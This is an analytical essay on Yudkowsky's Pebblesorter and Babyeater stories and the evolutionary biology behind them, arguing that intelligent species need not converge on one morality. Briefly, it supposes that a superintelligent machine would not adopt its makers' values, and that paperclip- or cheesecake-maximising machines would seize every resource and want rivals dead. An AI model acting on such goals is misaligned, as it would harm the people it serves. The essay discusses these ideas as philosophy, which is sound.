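Some biologists before 1966 believed that predators would limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. They relied on group selection, in which some groups survive or multiply more than others. When an experimenter later imposed strong group selection on beetles in a laboratory, the adults began eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae.

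In *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that the biologists had not thought of cannibalism because human brains search for solutions that humans would like. If a tribe faced a food shortage, someone might propose that each couple have only one child. Nobody would propose that everyone have as many children as possible and then hunt and eat each other's, starting with the girls. People don't spend time on ideas they would rank so low. But an idea's rank depends on who or what is ranking it, and natural selection does not share human preferences. Predators that limit their breeding leave fewer descendants than those that breed freely and eat their neighbours' young, so the genes for restraint disappear.

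People rarely make this mistake openly. A biologist who said "I would restrain the foxes' breeding, so evolution will too" would see the problem at once. Yudkowsky thinks that when people learn evolution does not work like a human mind, they usually keep their conclusion and find a new argument for it, such as that restrained foxes will somehow outbreed the others. He suspects that humans evolved a talent for this in tribal politics, where people benefited from sincerely arguing that the policy they preferred was best for everybody.

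Sidgwick's confidence that a superior bee would want a milder solution fits the description well, because a humane Victorian philosopher would have wanted one himself. He may still have been right, but his confidence is very weak evidence that he was. The same caution should apply to anyone who wants an alien to be shocking, because natural selection does not favor outcomes for being either humane or horrifying to people.

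One reader, J. Thomas, made the same charge against Yudkowsky. Thomas wrote that humans short of resources had not usually agreed to have fewer children, but had enslaved their neighbours and prevented them from having any. Yudkowsky replied that he had never said no human would think of such things, only that the reader and the biologists had not. He added that people often project the habits of rich countries rather than those of humanity. In the same discussion he rejected the suggestion that goals which almost any mind would adopt might amount to objective values. A machine whose only goal is paperclips and a machine whose only goal is cheesecakes would both try to survive and to seize every resource in the universe, and each would prefer the other dead.

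### The Pebblesorters

On 10 August 2008 Yudkowsky published *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, a parable about the Pebblesorters, a species that cares only about arranging pebbles in heaps of the correct size. They have strong intuitions about which heaps are correct but cannot explain what makes them so. Early in their history they built heaps of 23 and 29. A ruler named Biko then declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more. Over several centuries educated Pebblesorters came to feel that 91 was wrong, and they scattered all the heaps of that size, including Biko's original.

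Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over whether a heap of 1957 pebbles was correct. A philosopher ended it by placing a heap of 19 pebbles next to a heap of 103. The Pebblesorters cannot see why this worked, but the reader can: correct heaps have a prime number of pebbles, and 1957 is 19 times 103. Biko's heap of 91 pebbles was wrong because 91 is 7 times 13.

The Pebblesorters are about to build machines more intelligent than themselves. A group of sceptics, the Heap Relativists, warn that such a machine might have its own ideas and decide that heaps of 8 are correct. Most Pebblesorters find this ridiculous. They reason that civilisations have agreed about larger and larger heaps as they became richer and better educated, while their nearest animal relatives manage only heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally an incorrect 9. They conclude that a mind the size of a planet would easily see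 that 8 was wrong. Even if Biko had built a machine to make heaps of 91, they believe, it would have noticed the error as it grew cleverer and rewritten its own goal. Reassured, they start combining algorithms at random until something intelligent emerges.

Yudkowsky's story ends before the Pebblesorters finish their machine, but the reader can infer the rest. A very intelligent machine would know which numbers are prime, and it would probably understand what the Pebblesorters meant by "correct" much better than they did. But it would have no more reason to build prime heaps than the reader has, unless the Pebblesorters had happened to give it a desire for them.

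The Pebblesorters make real moral progress. They all care about the same property, primality, so their disputes are about arithmetic, and learning more arithmetic settles them. Humans and Pebblesorters have no such dispute, because a human can agree that 1957 is not prime without caring whether heaps have prime sizes. On Yudkowsky's account of what "right" means, the two species would not even be disagreeing about what is right. A long history of growing agreement among beings who share a standard is therefore weak evidence about beings who do not share it.

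Several readers doubted that human morality resembles pebble-sorting closely enough for the parable to work. One thought that humans share no hidden standard comparable to being prime, so some human disagreements would survive any amount of learning, which would make universal agreement even less likely than Yudkowsky suggests. Another objected that sorting pebbles is obviously arbitrary and the Pebblesorters never try to justify it, whereas people who argue about morality do give reasons. This second objection is a good one, because most readers are already certain that heap sizes don't matter, so they accept without argument that intelligence would not lead anyone to care about them. A realist thinks that suffering does matter, and can agree with everything in the parable while denying that an intelligent mind could be as indifferent to suffering as humans are to prime heaps.

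The Babyeaters are harder to dismiss in this way, because Yudkowsky gave them victims, along with human-like affections and a sense of honour, all of which the Pebblesorters lack. Apart from the wars, sorting pebbles hurts nobody, and a human who met a Pebblesorter could wish it luck and leave. Few readers are willing to shrug at a child pleading not to be eaten, and most want to say that the Babyeaters are making a mistake. A creature that mates only for the sake of its pebbles, like the paperclip machine, may seem to have a goal but no morality. *Are Sentient Pebblesorters Possible*, a 2026 forum post, is about whether a sentient being could have so fixed a goal.

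The other addition is an evolutionary history. The Babyeaters are meant to test whether natural selection pushes intelligent species towards a common morality. The Pebblesorters, like the paperclip machine, cannot test this, because Yudkowsky does not specify their origin or say whether they are biological. He says that the reason they care about heaps is "lost to this history". They may have been victims of runaway sexual selection, in which a trait spreads because mates happen to prefer it, or more powerful minds may have made them as a work of art.

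## The Babyeaters and the argument built on them, 2009

Yudkowsky described how natural selection led the Babyeaters to their values, which he had not done for the Pebblesorters. The account comes from the ship's psychologist, called the Xenopsychologist, who has spent one day reading the aliens' archive and is now humanity's only expert on alien minds. She begins with "I think I understand what happened", and nobody in the story checks whether she is right.

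### How eating children became good

The aliens in *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* are tall crystalline creatures that look something like insects. They bounce over fields of sharp rock and talk by flickering lights inside their bodies. They have no sperm or eggs. Two parents intertwine for days and build a child out of their bodily fluids, which harden into crystal. Their brains are small and dense, so even a child with a tiny body has a full-sized brain.

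According to the Xenopsychologist, the Babyeaters' ancestors bred like fish and produced hundreds of young in a season. When these ancestors were about as clever as chimpanzees, they learned to tend crystal for food, a kind of farming. The adults formed tribes to guard their land and look after the crystal. They also began to keep the tribe's young in a pen so they could feed them, but could not grow enough crystal for so many.

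The shared pen gave every parent a reason to have more children than the tribe could feed. Suppose a tribe has enough food to raise ten children and its pen holds a thousand. A parent who put in a hundred can expect one to survive. If that parent puts in two hundred instead, the pen holds eleven hundred and nearly two of them can be expected to survive. So no parent gains by having fewer children. But if the tribe divides food for ten among a thousand, almost all of the children will die. More survive if the adults kill most of them early and feed the rest properly. Yudkowsky added in a comment that young Babyeaters need few resources until they begin to grow rapidly, and that the adults eat them just before that stage, when the children can already think and talk.

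Although the winnowing helps the tribe, each parent would do best if the others ate their children and it spared its own. Biologists expect selection to favour such cheats, which is why they doubt that group selection can work among unrelated animals. The Xenopsychologist says it can work when the group punishes cheating, because cheating then no longer benefits the parent. Babyeater tribes treated parents who hid a child, or favoured their own children during the winnowing, the way human tribes treat traitors. They also punished anyone who failed to punish a cheat.

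Yudkowsky told readers that the essential premise of the species was this kind of punishment combined with wars of extermination between tribes. He noted that Babyeaters don't have two sexes, so a defeated tribe would vanish instead of losing only its men. Some readers doubted that selection could have worked like this.

The parents who enforced the winnowing needed strong emotions to do it. As their societies grew more complex, honour, friendship and concern for the tribe developed from those emotions. The Xenopsychologist derives conscience from the urge to punish merciful parents, whereas Darwin had derived it from social instincts such as sympathy, but arrives at several of the same virtues.

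The children do not have these emotions yet. In the second part of *Three Worlds Collide*, one officer wonders whether they want to be eaten, and the Xenopsychologist says that of course they don't. They run from their parents, and evolution would have removed any that didn't. They play, explore and try out new ideas, much as human children do. The ship's engineer works out that a child's brain, which is made of hard crystal, takes about a month to break down in the parent's stomach, and that the child is probably in a lot of pain. Each year the Babyeaters kill ten times as many children as there are adults.

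So most Babyeaters who ever lived died without holding the Babyeater ethic. Survivors acquire it as they grow up, the way humans acquire an interest in sex, without anyone having to argue them into it.

### A code that holds together

The Babyeaters' word for "good" literally means "to eat children", and they use the same symbol for "wrong" and "mercy". They have no concept of forgiveness. If a Babyeater sees someone treat an offender leniently, it assumes that the offender is that person's ally or useful puppet, or that the person is too lazy or cowardly to take revenge. Their first message to the humans follows from their idea of goodness, because they took the human ship's failure to attack as a sign that its crew were good and therefore ate babies.

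One reader wondered how such a society could survive, since forgiveness is how people usually end a cycle of revenge. Another replied that exterminating the other side also ends it, which is how the Babyeaters' early wars ended. They stopped fighting only after they adopted the scientific method, and with it the idea of a reasonable mistake, in which someone with nothing wrong with them reasons well from too little evidence and reaches a false conclusion. They came to think that when a large group all did something wrong, it was probably a mistake of this kind, and that they did not need to kill everyone who had made it. They could make peace without forgiveness because they no longer thought there had been an offence.

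In their last war, the Babyeaters who used the scientific method killed all those who found it immoral. The survivors joined into one tribe that has been at peace ever since. It still executes individuals if it thinks an inherent flaw made them break its norms.

The Babyeaters used to kill whole peoples for their errors, but stopped when they better understood why people make errors. This is moral progress of the kind the Pebblesorters made. But the same improvement in reasoning did not lead the Babyeaters to question the winnowing.

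The Babyeaters also kept eating babies when they could have removed the original reason for it by limiting births. One of Yudkowsky's readers thought their main value was sacrificing the individual for the group. If so, they would share a principle with humans but apply it differently, which is the kind of difference Cobbe was willing to allow. A second reader answered that the good of the group explains how the Babyeaters came to value eating babies, but plays no part in their moral reasoning. On this reading, eating babies is a terminal value, meaning that they value it for its own sake.

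Their refusal to limit births supports the second reader, because a species that killed only to prevent starvation would have stopped. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the Babyeaters also regard eating one's children as proof of loyalty to the tribe, and they might still want that proof long after the last famine. Later in the story, the Super Happy People propose that the Babyeaters continue eating their young, but only those that have not yet become conscious. The negotiations fail, but the proposal includes other demands, and Yudkowsky does not say which demands the Babyeaters refused.

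But Yudkowsky plainly meant the aliens to value baby-eating for its own sake. When a reader asked how they could confuse goodness with baby-eating when they understood that survival was good, he replied, "What good is life without eating babies?"

### Arguments in both directions

An officer called the Lady Sensory asks whether the Babyeaters could be persuaded. The Confessor is doubtful, and the Xenopsychologist explains that it might be unwise even to try, because if the Babyeaters ever came to believe they had committed so great a wrong, nothing could stop them from hunting down and exterminating themselves.

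The Xenopsychologist's warning implies that the two species would have to disagree in their moral beliefs. Yudkowsky had earlier described a mind that knows it is "fuzzle" to pull a toddler off the train tracks and does nothing about it. She expects the Babyeaters, by contrast, to act on their moral beliefs even if that means destroying their own species, although some parents have cheated during the winnowing. If she is right, coming to share moral beliefs would also lead the two species to share motivations. The crew doubt that they could change the Babyeaters' beliefs.

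The ship's captain, Akon, later admits that he has been composing such a message in his head. The Xenopsychologist tells him that the aliens rationalise even more than humans do, but that nobody could twist them into believing "that eating babies was not a babyeating thing". The obstacle can't be only a matter of vocabulary, though this wording makes it sound like one. The Babyeaters could invent a new word for what humans mean by "good", learn to use it perfectly, and still not want to do what it described.

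The Babyeaters are the first to try persuasion. While the crew are arguing, the alien ship sends two megabytes of text that opens like a hymn and urges humans to eat their own children. The Babyeaters realise that instincts might differ from star to star, so they try to argue from universal principles. They say that parents who produce many offspring and eat nearly all of them select strongly among their young, so if humans did the same, they would evolve faster and their species would last longer. They think this should convince anyone, because evolution and survival are universal.

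The Babyeaters' evolutionary argument for eating their young convinces nobody on the human ship. The Lady Sensory points out that human reproduction already selects among millions of sperm and hundreds of eggs. The Lord Pilot asks whether the Babyeaters have ever tried to evolve faster still by producing thousands of young instead of hundreds. They easily could, but they haven't. The Lady Sensory then wonders whether they might accept some equivalent of sperm selection in place of the winnowing. The Xenopsychologist replies, a little impatiently, that the Babyeaters were eating babies for millions of years before they knew what evolution was. They found this justification afterwards, so refuting it would not change their behaviour. Yudkowsky had described the same habit of after-the-fact justification in people the previous summer.

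The hymn also appeals to values that humans hold. Its authors write that eating one's children proves sacrifice and loyalty, and that human authorities have praised both. They quote Adolf Hitler as one of these authorities because they assume that humans would only choose a leader they admired for his moral judgment. The argument would fail even with better authorities, because people admire parents for making sacrifices to protect their children, not for sacrificing the children themselves.

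The scene invites readers to imagine a human philosopher trying to prove from universal principles that infanticide is wrong, and the Babyeaters finding the proof equally feeble. The comparison is not quite fair, because the crew can reject the evolutionary argument for overlooking how humans reproduce, and a better argument for some moral conclusion might still persuade both species. The Confessor nevertheless insists that at least one person should read the whole text, because the Babyeaters wrote it honestly and in good will.

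Even so, the crew does not tolerate what the Babyeaters do. When the ship's Master of Fandom, its expert on fiction, starts to say that nobody can impose human standards on another species, the Lady Sensory slaps him. She then asks whether it would be right for the Babyeaters to eat human children just because they wanted to. The Lord Pilot says no, and she asks what difference it makes that the children are not human. A relativist about species would find this hard to answer, since few people think a Babyeater's values would excuse it for eating a human child, though the question would not move a Babyeater.

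### The aliens in Babyeater fiction

Most of the aliens in the Babyeaters' own science fiction are crystalline and eat their children. The Master of Fandom thinks writers seldom question this because they want aliens that readers can sympathise with. In some stories, wise elder aliens teach that intelligence and cooperation depend on eating babies, because the size of the tribe has to be controlled. They add that a species that somehow managed without it would destroy itself in war. In rarer stories, explorers meet monsters that do not eat their children. These monsters breed like bacteria, fight each other like rats and hate all art and beauty, and the explorers have to exterminate them.

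Human readers know that the elders are wrong, because humans are a counterexample. But the Babyeaters have a respectable reason for believing the elders, because in the only history they know, honour and friendship grew out of the winnowing. Human writers also reason from a single history when they predict that any species able to cross space must have learned compassion. Yudkowsky's device works well against this argument for convergence, but it can't show that convergence is false, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

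Some guesses of this kind are right, even in the story. When Akon first sees that the alien ship has left itself undefended, he thinks that surely no species could colonise space without understanding the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game theory problem, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The Confessor warns Akon that he is assuming too much about aliens, but the Babyeaters do cooperate. Akon's guess had a better basis than the elders' theory, because the advantages of cooperating do not depend on a species' ancestry.

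The humans also begin to behave like Babyeaters. Within a day of reading about the punishment of non-punishers, the Lord Pilot proposes it for his own crewmates. He wants to invade and rescue the children, and the Master of Fandom, who does not think the aliens are evil, asks him, "Are you going to punish me, because I don't want to punish them?" Soon afterwards the Pilot threatens to burn down anyone who stands in his way.

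### What the two species share

The Babyeaters have a great deal in common with humans.

| Subject | What both species have | What remains different |
|---|---|---|
| Science | The same physical laws and nearly all the same measured constants | Humans have better technology |
| Probability | A formal theory of reasoning under uncertainty | The Babyeaters' peace followed from theirs |
| Cooperation | Neither ship fires on the other | Babyeaters would attack anyone they judged to have broken the norm |
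| Honour, friendship, loyalty | Both value them | The Babyeaters' versions grew out of the winnowing |
| Love of children | Parents in both species feel it | Babyeater parents have a duty to overcome it |
| Art and fiction | Both tell stories and write verse | The Babyeaters think all stories are about sacrifice and loss |
| Peace | Centuries without war | Babyeaters still execute heretics |
| Forgiveness | Nothing in common | Babyeaters have no such concept |
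| Killing children | Nothing in common | Babyeaters regard it as the core of goodness |

The Babyeaters' physics agrees with human physics except on one constant, which they put at ten billion times the human figure. The engineer tests it and finds that the aliens are right. Human physicists had apparently published a false value long ago to hide that an ordinary ship's drive can blow up a star.

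Cooperation is harder to explain than agreement about physics, because each side comes to find the other's way of life repellent. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] War and/or Peace (2/8)*, calls the encounter "the true prisoner's dilemma" in a one-line summary of the second part. In the usual version, people tend to feel some sympathy for the other player, which makes cooperating easier. Akon lacks that sympathy but still refuses to fire, because the Babyeaters did not fire even after they had enough information to work out that humans don't eat babies. One reader objected that this was not a real Prisoner's Dilemma, since either ship could have protected itself by putting up its deflectors without harming the other. That is a fair point about the game theory, but two species with opposed values still keep the peace for a while.

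Yudkowsky grants much of what a believer in convergent selection would predict. Both species live in groups and have evolved loyalty, fairness and love of their young. Akon had expected this to be enough. In the fourth part, he complains that sharing empathy, fairness and art gives the species only enough common outlook to horrify one another.

His complaint suggests that shared virtues are weak evidence of a shared morality. People can be loyal to almost any cause, and a Babyeater shows its loyalty and courage in the winnowing. Two species could agree on many virtues and still disagree completely about how a virtuous person would treat a child.

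### A moral civilisation

The Babyeaters would be a poor example of a different morality if they were driven only by appetite. Watts, who called their civilisation "undeniably moral" in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, plainly thought there was more to it. Their code binds every adult, puts duty above inclination, and forbids parents to favour their own children. "Moral" here describes the kind of code they have, so someone who thinks the code is monstrous can still call it moral.

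Yudkowsky told a reader that the Babyeaters were not supposed to be completely evil, and that a conflict between good and good can hold an audience better than a war against orcs. He was not the first to imagine aliens that kill their young. One of Watts's readers pointed to Iain Banks's novel *The Algebraist*, in which the inhabitants of gas clouds hunt their own fully developed children. Yudkowsky added the idea that the killing is the source of the species' other virtues.

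Another reader told Watts that the Babyeaters were simply wrong, because the suffering they caused far outweighed the benefits and they rationalised too much to see this. Watts replied that how badly someone suffers depends on what they are used to, since two bowls of rice a day would be a windfall to some people and a hardship to Bill Gates. He thought that anyone who called the Babyeaters simply wrong was treating human standards as the norm for everybody, and that groups who had treated their own standards this way in the past had rarely fared well in the end.

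The rice example is a weak defence of the Babyeaters. It shows that suffering varies with the sufferer, which the reader had not denied, and nothing in the story suggests that a Babyeater child is used to being digested. The reader answered that a fair judge would have to understand what everyone involved was going through, including the ninety-nine per cent who do not survive the winnowing, rather than apply a human standard. The reader suggested making the adults feel a child's agony directly, to overcome their rationalisations, but was not sure that even this would work.

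Feeling the children's pain might not turn the adult Babyeaters against the winnowing. They already love their children, and they think the winnowing is noble partly because it is so hard on the parents. If they also felt the children's pain, they might conclude that the sacrifice was even greater than they had thought.

### The argument in numbered steps

Yudkowsky never set out the argument formally. It can be reconstructed from the story and his posts of 2008 as follows.

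1. Natural selection can produce an intelligent, social species that values for its own sake something humans find abhorrent. Yudkowsky assumes this in the story and sketches a history to make it believable.
2. Such a species can have a real morality, with duties and a conscience. He shows this by describing one.
3. Its morality can be consistent, and compatible with science, cooperation and peace. He shows this too, as far as a storyteller can.
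4. How a mind responds to a moral argument depends on the values and habits of reasoning it already has, so no argument persuades every possible mind. He argued for this in the posts of 2008.
5. Neither the Babyeaters' other values nor reason itself would lead them to give up the winnowing, however much they learned and however long they thought. He assumes this.
6. Therefore the Babyeaters would not come to share human moral beliefs, or to act on them.
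7. Therefore intelligent species that evolved separately need not converge on one morality.

The second and third steps are "shown" only in a weak sense. The story describes the Babyeaters' society in enough detail for readers to look for contradictions, and few readers found any in its ethics. But something can look consistent and still be impossible, like the staircases M. C. Escher drew.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth step, which the fourth does not establish. Even if some possible mind would resist any given argument, the Babyeaters might not resist every argument against eating children. They might find a reason to stop among their own values, as Street's account of reflection allows, most obviously in their love for their children. Yudkowsky anticipated this by making the conflict between love and duty the central theme of their culture. They have examined it more thoroughly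 than anything else and have concluded that overcoming the love is what makes the act good. This makes it plausible that the value is reflectively stable as far as their own feelings are concerned. It does not answer a Kantian, who thinks that reason would condemn the winnowing whatever the Babyeaters felt. On that question, the story offers only the Confessor's opinion and one unsuccessful hymn.

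The argument concludes that evolved minds need not share a morality, and a moral realist can accept all seven steps. To conclude that there are no moral truths, one would have to add the premise that sufficiently intelligent minds would discover any that existed, and many realists would reject that premise.

The conclusion is also only that species *need* not converge, so a single exception would establish it, even if nearly every other species agreed with humans. Akon goes further in the fourth part, where he infers from meeting two alien species that nearly all the others will probably be just as hard to live with. His inference rests on a small sample of fictional species that Yudkowsky invented.

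He told his readers that he needed baby-eating aliens for the story, so for the first step he "wrote the bottom line first" and then filled in an explanation. He added that he believed the point he was using the aliens to make and knew of nothing in evolutionary biology that ruled out such aliens.

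## Could such a species evolve?

The first step of Yudkowsky's argument is that natural selection can produce an intelligent, social species that values something abhorrent for its own sake. His Xenopsychologist explains the Babyeaters as a product of group selection backed by punishment. Yudkowsky's earlier writing on group selection gives good reasons to doubt that it could have produced the winnowing on its own.

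### When group selection works

In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), Yudkowsky works out what it would take for predators to evolve to limit their own breeding, as some biologists once expected them to. If some foxes breed less, other foxes can eat the rabbits they leave, so restraint can spread only if its benefits go mainly to foxes that also carry the genes for it.

The essay gives the condition as an inequality:

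C/B < F_ST

C is what the altruist loses and B is what the recipients gain, both counted in offspring. F_ST is the average relatedness between an animal and a random neighbour, where a neighbour is anyone who benefits. It is close to zero if the animals mix freely, and one if the animals within each group are genetically identical. Suppose a fox loses one surviving cub by holding back, and its neighbours raise four more between them, so C/B is a quarter. If the neighbours are full siblings, with a relatedness of a half, restraint spreads. If their relatedness is only a tenth, restraint dies out, even though the foxes as a whole gain three cubs each time one holds back.

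Yudkowsky illustrates how demanding this is with a computer simulation. In it, altruists lose 3 per cent of their fitness, and an all-altruist group is twice as fit as an entirely selfish one. Each group has 25 members, and animals from other groups replace 20 per cent of those that die. These settings favour altruism, but small changes to them are enough to defeat it.

| Change to the simulation | Result |
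|---|---|
| None | Altruists and selfish animals coexist |
| Groups of 50 instead of 25 | Selfishness takes over |
| Cost of 6 per cent instead of 3 | Selfishness takes over |
| Half the benefit | Selfishness takes over, or nearly does |

Group size matters because small groups differ more by chance. A group of five may happen to contain four altruists, but a group of fifty will usually have about the same mixture as the whole population, so selection between groups has little effect. According to the essay, if altruism lowers an individual's fitness by more than 10 per cent, groups can have only about five members.

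Honest winnowing would require a far greater sacrifice than that. In the tribe that can feed only ten of the thousand children in its pen, a parent with a hundred children there can expect one to survive if it winnows honestly, and about two if it hides one and manages to feed it. An honest parent therefore gives up about half of its potential surviving offspring. If the adults are unrelated, no plausible benefit to the tribe would satisfy the inequality.

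The Babyeaters' ancestors did meet some of the other conditions. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* states that group selection is most effective when groups are small, their members are closely related, groups rarely exchange migrants, and a group that fails leaves no survivors to breed elsewhere. Wars of extermination would meet the last condition almost fully. The paper adds that most biologists think this combination is too rare for group selection to explain much cooperation.

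### Wade's flour beetles

*The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* draws its lesson from an experiment that the biologist Michael Wade published in 1976. Wade kept many separate populations of red flour beetles and counted the adults every 37 days. In one treatment he used the populations with the most adults to found the next set, and in another he used those with the fewest. In a control treatment he did not select among populations, so only selection among individuals could change the beetles.

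*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, the lines Wade had selected for large populations averaged 178 beetles and those he had selected for small populations averaged 20. Wade reported that the controls fell from over 200 adults to about 50 in the same period, and he attributed this to selection among individuals. A beetle can gain from behaviour that shrinks its population. For example, an adult that eats another's eggs gets a meal and removes future competitors of its own young.

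Yudkowsky wrote that in the lines selected for small size, the adults "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae". He called this "massively obvious in retrospect" and used the result again in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*. This was also the only real experiment he mentioned when readers questioned the Babyeaters' evolution.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, looked for this result in Wade's paper while writing his essay *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024). In a footnote, he reports that the table on page 4607 shows nearly the opposite. Adults in the small-population lines ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than control adults, and at about the same rates as adults in the large-population lines. He found nothing about female larvae.

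Wade explains that the table's averages for each treatment are misleading. The small-population lines differed significantly from one another in five of the nine traits he measured. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, while others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs. Wade's explanation was that "there are many ways to achieve low population size".

Yudkowsky was therefore right that selection for small groups can produce beetles that eat more young, but this happened in only some of Wade's lines. Other lines laid fewer eggs, which is close to the restrained breeding that Yudkowsky said such selection would "of course" not produce. The paper doesn't appear to support the claim about female larvae. If some lines had eaten mainly females, the sex ratio should have varied among the lines, but Wade measured it and it seems not to have. Carlsmith wondered whether Yudkowsky had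 another paper in mind. Wade published a follow-up in the journal *Evolution* in 1979, but the only Wade paper Yudkowsky cites is the one from 1976.

Even if Yudkowsky had described the result correctly, it would be weak support for the Babyeaters. Wade's small-population lines succeeded by being small because he selected for small size. A Babyeater tribe succeeds by raising more adults than its enemies, so Wade's large-population lines are the closer comparison. Adults in those lines ate fewer young than the controls did. The comparison is still loose, because beetles do not farm and the Babyeaters' winnowing is supposed to increase the number of survivors. The beetles also ate eggs and larvae opportunistically, whereas the Babyeaters follow a rule that applies equally to everyone's children.

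The beetles do show that selection can easily change how much a species eats its young. Flinn and Campbell (2012), in *Effects of Flour Conditioning on Cannibalism of T. castaneum Eggs and Pupae*, describe cannibalism as a very important influence on the numbers of red flour beetles. In their experiment, larvae ate the most eggs, about twelve over four days. Luyten, MacPherson and Stevens studied two strains of a related beetle, one much more cannibalistic than the other. The strains had kept this difference for over two decades without further artificial selection, so it must be inherited.

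### Evidence since the beetles

Group selection has a better reputation now than it had when the group selectionists Yudkowsky describes lost their argument. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes two ways that William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, bred laying hens. He first bred from the most productive hen in each cage, and egg production fell because the hens that laid most were often those that attacked their neighbours. When he instead bred from every hen in the most productive cages, production rose by 160 per cent in six generations. Deaths from pecking fell from 68 per cent to under 9 per cent over the same period, according to Indiana University's *IU biologist's landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026).

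The landmark research in that title is a review by Wade and four colleagues. Marín, Clark and colleagues (2026) searched nearly 3,000 articles and found 280 studies with direct evidence of selection at more than one level, about 90 per cent of them on groups of organisms. *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* (Philson, Martin and Blumstein, 2025), which shares an author with the review, used 19 years of records of wild yellow-bellied marmots. It found selection on the structure of groups as well as on individual behaviour, though only in particular contexts.

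The review shows that group selection can happen. It is less helpful about how often group selection overcomes strong selection in the opposite direction, as the winnowing would require. Many of the studies are breeding experiments in which a person chose the winning groups, and the review acknowledges that studies finding no effect may have gone unpublished. The hens in each of Muir's cages were also sisters. Their relatedness does not explain why one of his methods worked and the other failed, since he used sisters for both, but a tribe of unrelated adults would not have had that advantage.

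Lecture slides from the University of Utah list the usual reasons to doubt group selection. Groups differ from one another less than individuals do, migration makes them more alike, and they last for many generations, so selection among them is slow. But the slides also note that selection among groups of flour beetles was stronger than the models had predicted. According to Prosocial World, this is because the models assumed simple genes for selfishness or altruism, whereas the traits of real groups depend on complicated interactions, so groups that start out nearly alike can become very different. If so, the simulation in Yudkowsky's essay may underestimate group selection. It would still have to be wrong by a very large factor for selection to produce parents who voluntarily give up half their surviving offspring.

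### Punishment, and what it can stabilise

The parents in the story do not give up their children voluntarily. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* mentions in passing that evolved enforcement mechanisms "change the game entirely", and the Babyeaters' evolution depends on that exception.

The best-known analysis of how punishment does this is *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, a 1992 paper by the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the environmental scientist Peter Richerson. In their model, members of a group first choose whether to cooperate, at a loss to themselves, and then whether to punish those who did not. Punishing harms the punisher, but it harms the target more.

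Suppose that obeying a tribe's norm leaves a parent with one fewer surviving child, and being punished for disobeying leaves it with two fewer. Parents then do better by obeying. However, a parent who obeys and leaves the punishing to others does better still, since it avoids the effort and danger. Such parents would gradually replace the punishers, and disobeying would become advantageous again. Punishing those who don't punish removes their advantage. It also takes little effort to maintain, because when nearly everyone obeys, hardly anyone needs punishing.

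This reasoning applies whatever the norm requires. Boyd and Richerson concluded that a strategy of obeying, punishing offenders and punishing those who fail to punish can stabilise any behaviour that disadvantages the individual who performs it, whether or not it benefits the group, if the punishment is severe enough. The "anything else" in their title refers to this result. Norms of sharing food and of eating one's children could both persist in this way.

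This supports the Babyeaters' evolution better than Wade's experiment does, but the result applies only once a norm is already common. A single enforcer in a tribe of fifty would have to punish forty-nine others, and would probably do worse than any of them, so the model doesn't explain how the winnowing began. It also doesn't explain why the winnowing would evolve rather than any other norm, since a tribe could enforce a limit on births in the same way. The model also doesn't cover motives. A Babyeater that obeyed out of fear would leave as many descendants as one that thought the act holy, provided its neighbours could not tell the difference. The Xenopsychologist's account needs the further assumption that sincere enthusiasm was the safest way to avoid suspicion, which is plausible but not part of the model.

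### Carl's objections

A reader whom Yudkowsky addressed as Carl made the most thorough criticism of the Babyeaters' evolution, in the comments under *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*. He began by asking why each family did not keep its own pen. The tribe could still share food that was hard to store, and each parent would feed its own young from its share. A parent would then gain nothing from having more children than it could feed, so ordinary selection on individuals would reduce the number of births. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* describes the same effect in an animal that lays four big eggs instead of eight small ones because more of its young survive.

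Yudkowsky replied that evolution fails to do many things that would be good ideas. Carl thought parents feeding their own young would be much easier to evolve than a tribe of parents who police one another fairly. Parents in the story can already recognise their own children, since some go easier on them during the winnowing, and many animals feed their young selectively. Yudkowsky later suggested that large shared pens might be more efficient to run, or that families with small pens might lose their young to predators he called "Crystal Dragons".

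Carl then argued that the shared pen would create a problem that the winnowing does not solve. Parents add their own children to the pen, but the food they add feeds everyone's. Selection within the tribe would therefore favour parents who spent all their energy on having children and none on farming. The Babyeaters punish mercy, but that does not make anyone tend the crystal. A tribe could survive only by also punishing those who contributed little food. Carl expected that norm to limit births to what the food supply could support, which would leave few surplus children to eat.

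Yudkowsky was not convinced, so Carl gave him numbers. He imagined a tribe whose members spend 90 per cent of their effort on reproduction and 10 per cent on food. They produce 5,000 offspring, eat all but 30, and have just enough food for those. Suppose a gene appears that inclines its carriers to enforce more farming. If births and food both rise in proportion to effort, Carl's figures give the following results.

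| Effort spent on births | Children born | Children the tribe can feed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 5,000 | 30 |
| 50 per cent | About 2,800 | 150 |
| About 5 per cent | About 285 | About 285 |

A tribe that reached the last row would eat no one and raise more than nine times as many adults as its neighbours. If tribes fought wars of extermination, it would soon wipe those neighbours out. The group selection that Yudkowsky used to explain how the winnowing became established would therefore eliminate it.

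Yudkowsky's best answer was that Carl had overestimated the effort spent on the children who are eaten. The adults eat them just before the stage of rapid growth, so nearly all the effort of raising a child might come after the winnowing. Suppose producing all 5,000 children took only 5 per cent of the tribe's effort and raising the 30 survivors took the other 95. Abolishing the surplus births would then allow the tribe to raise 31 or 32 children instead of 30. A gene with such a small advantage might never become established, particularly if the tribe treated its first carriers as heretics. Yudkowsky added that the winnowing might even make up for the wasted effort by weeding out children with poor immune systems or low intelligence. The Babyeaters use a similar argument in their message to the humans.

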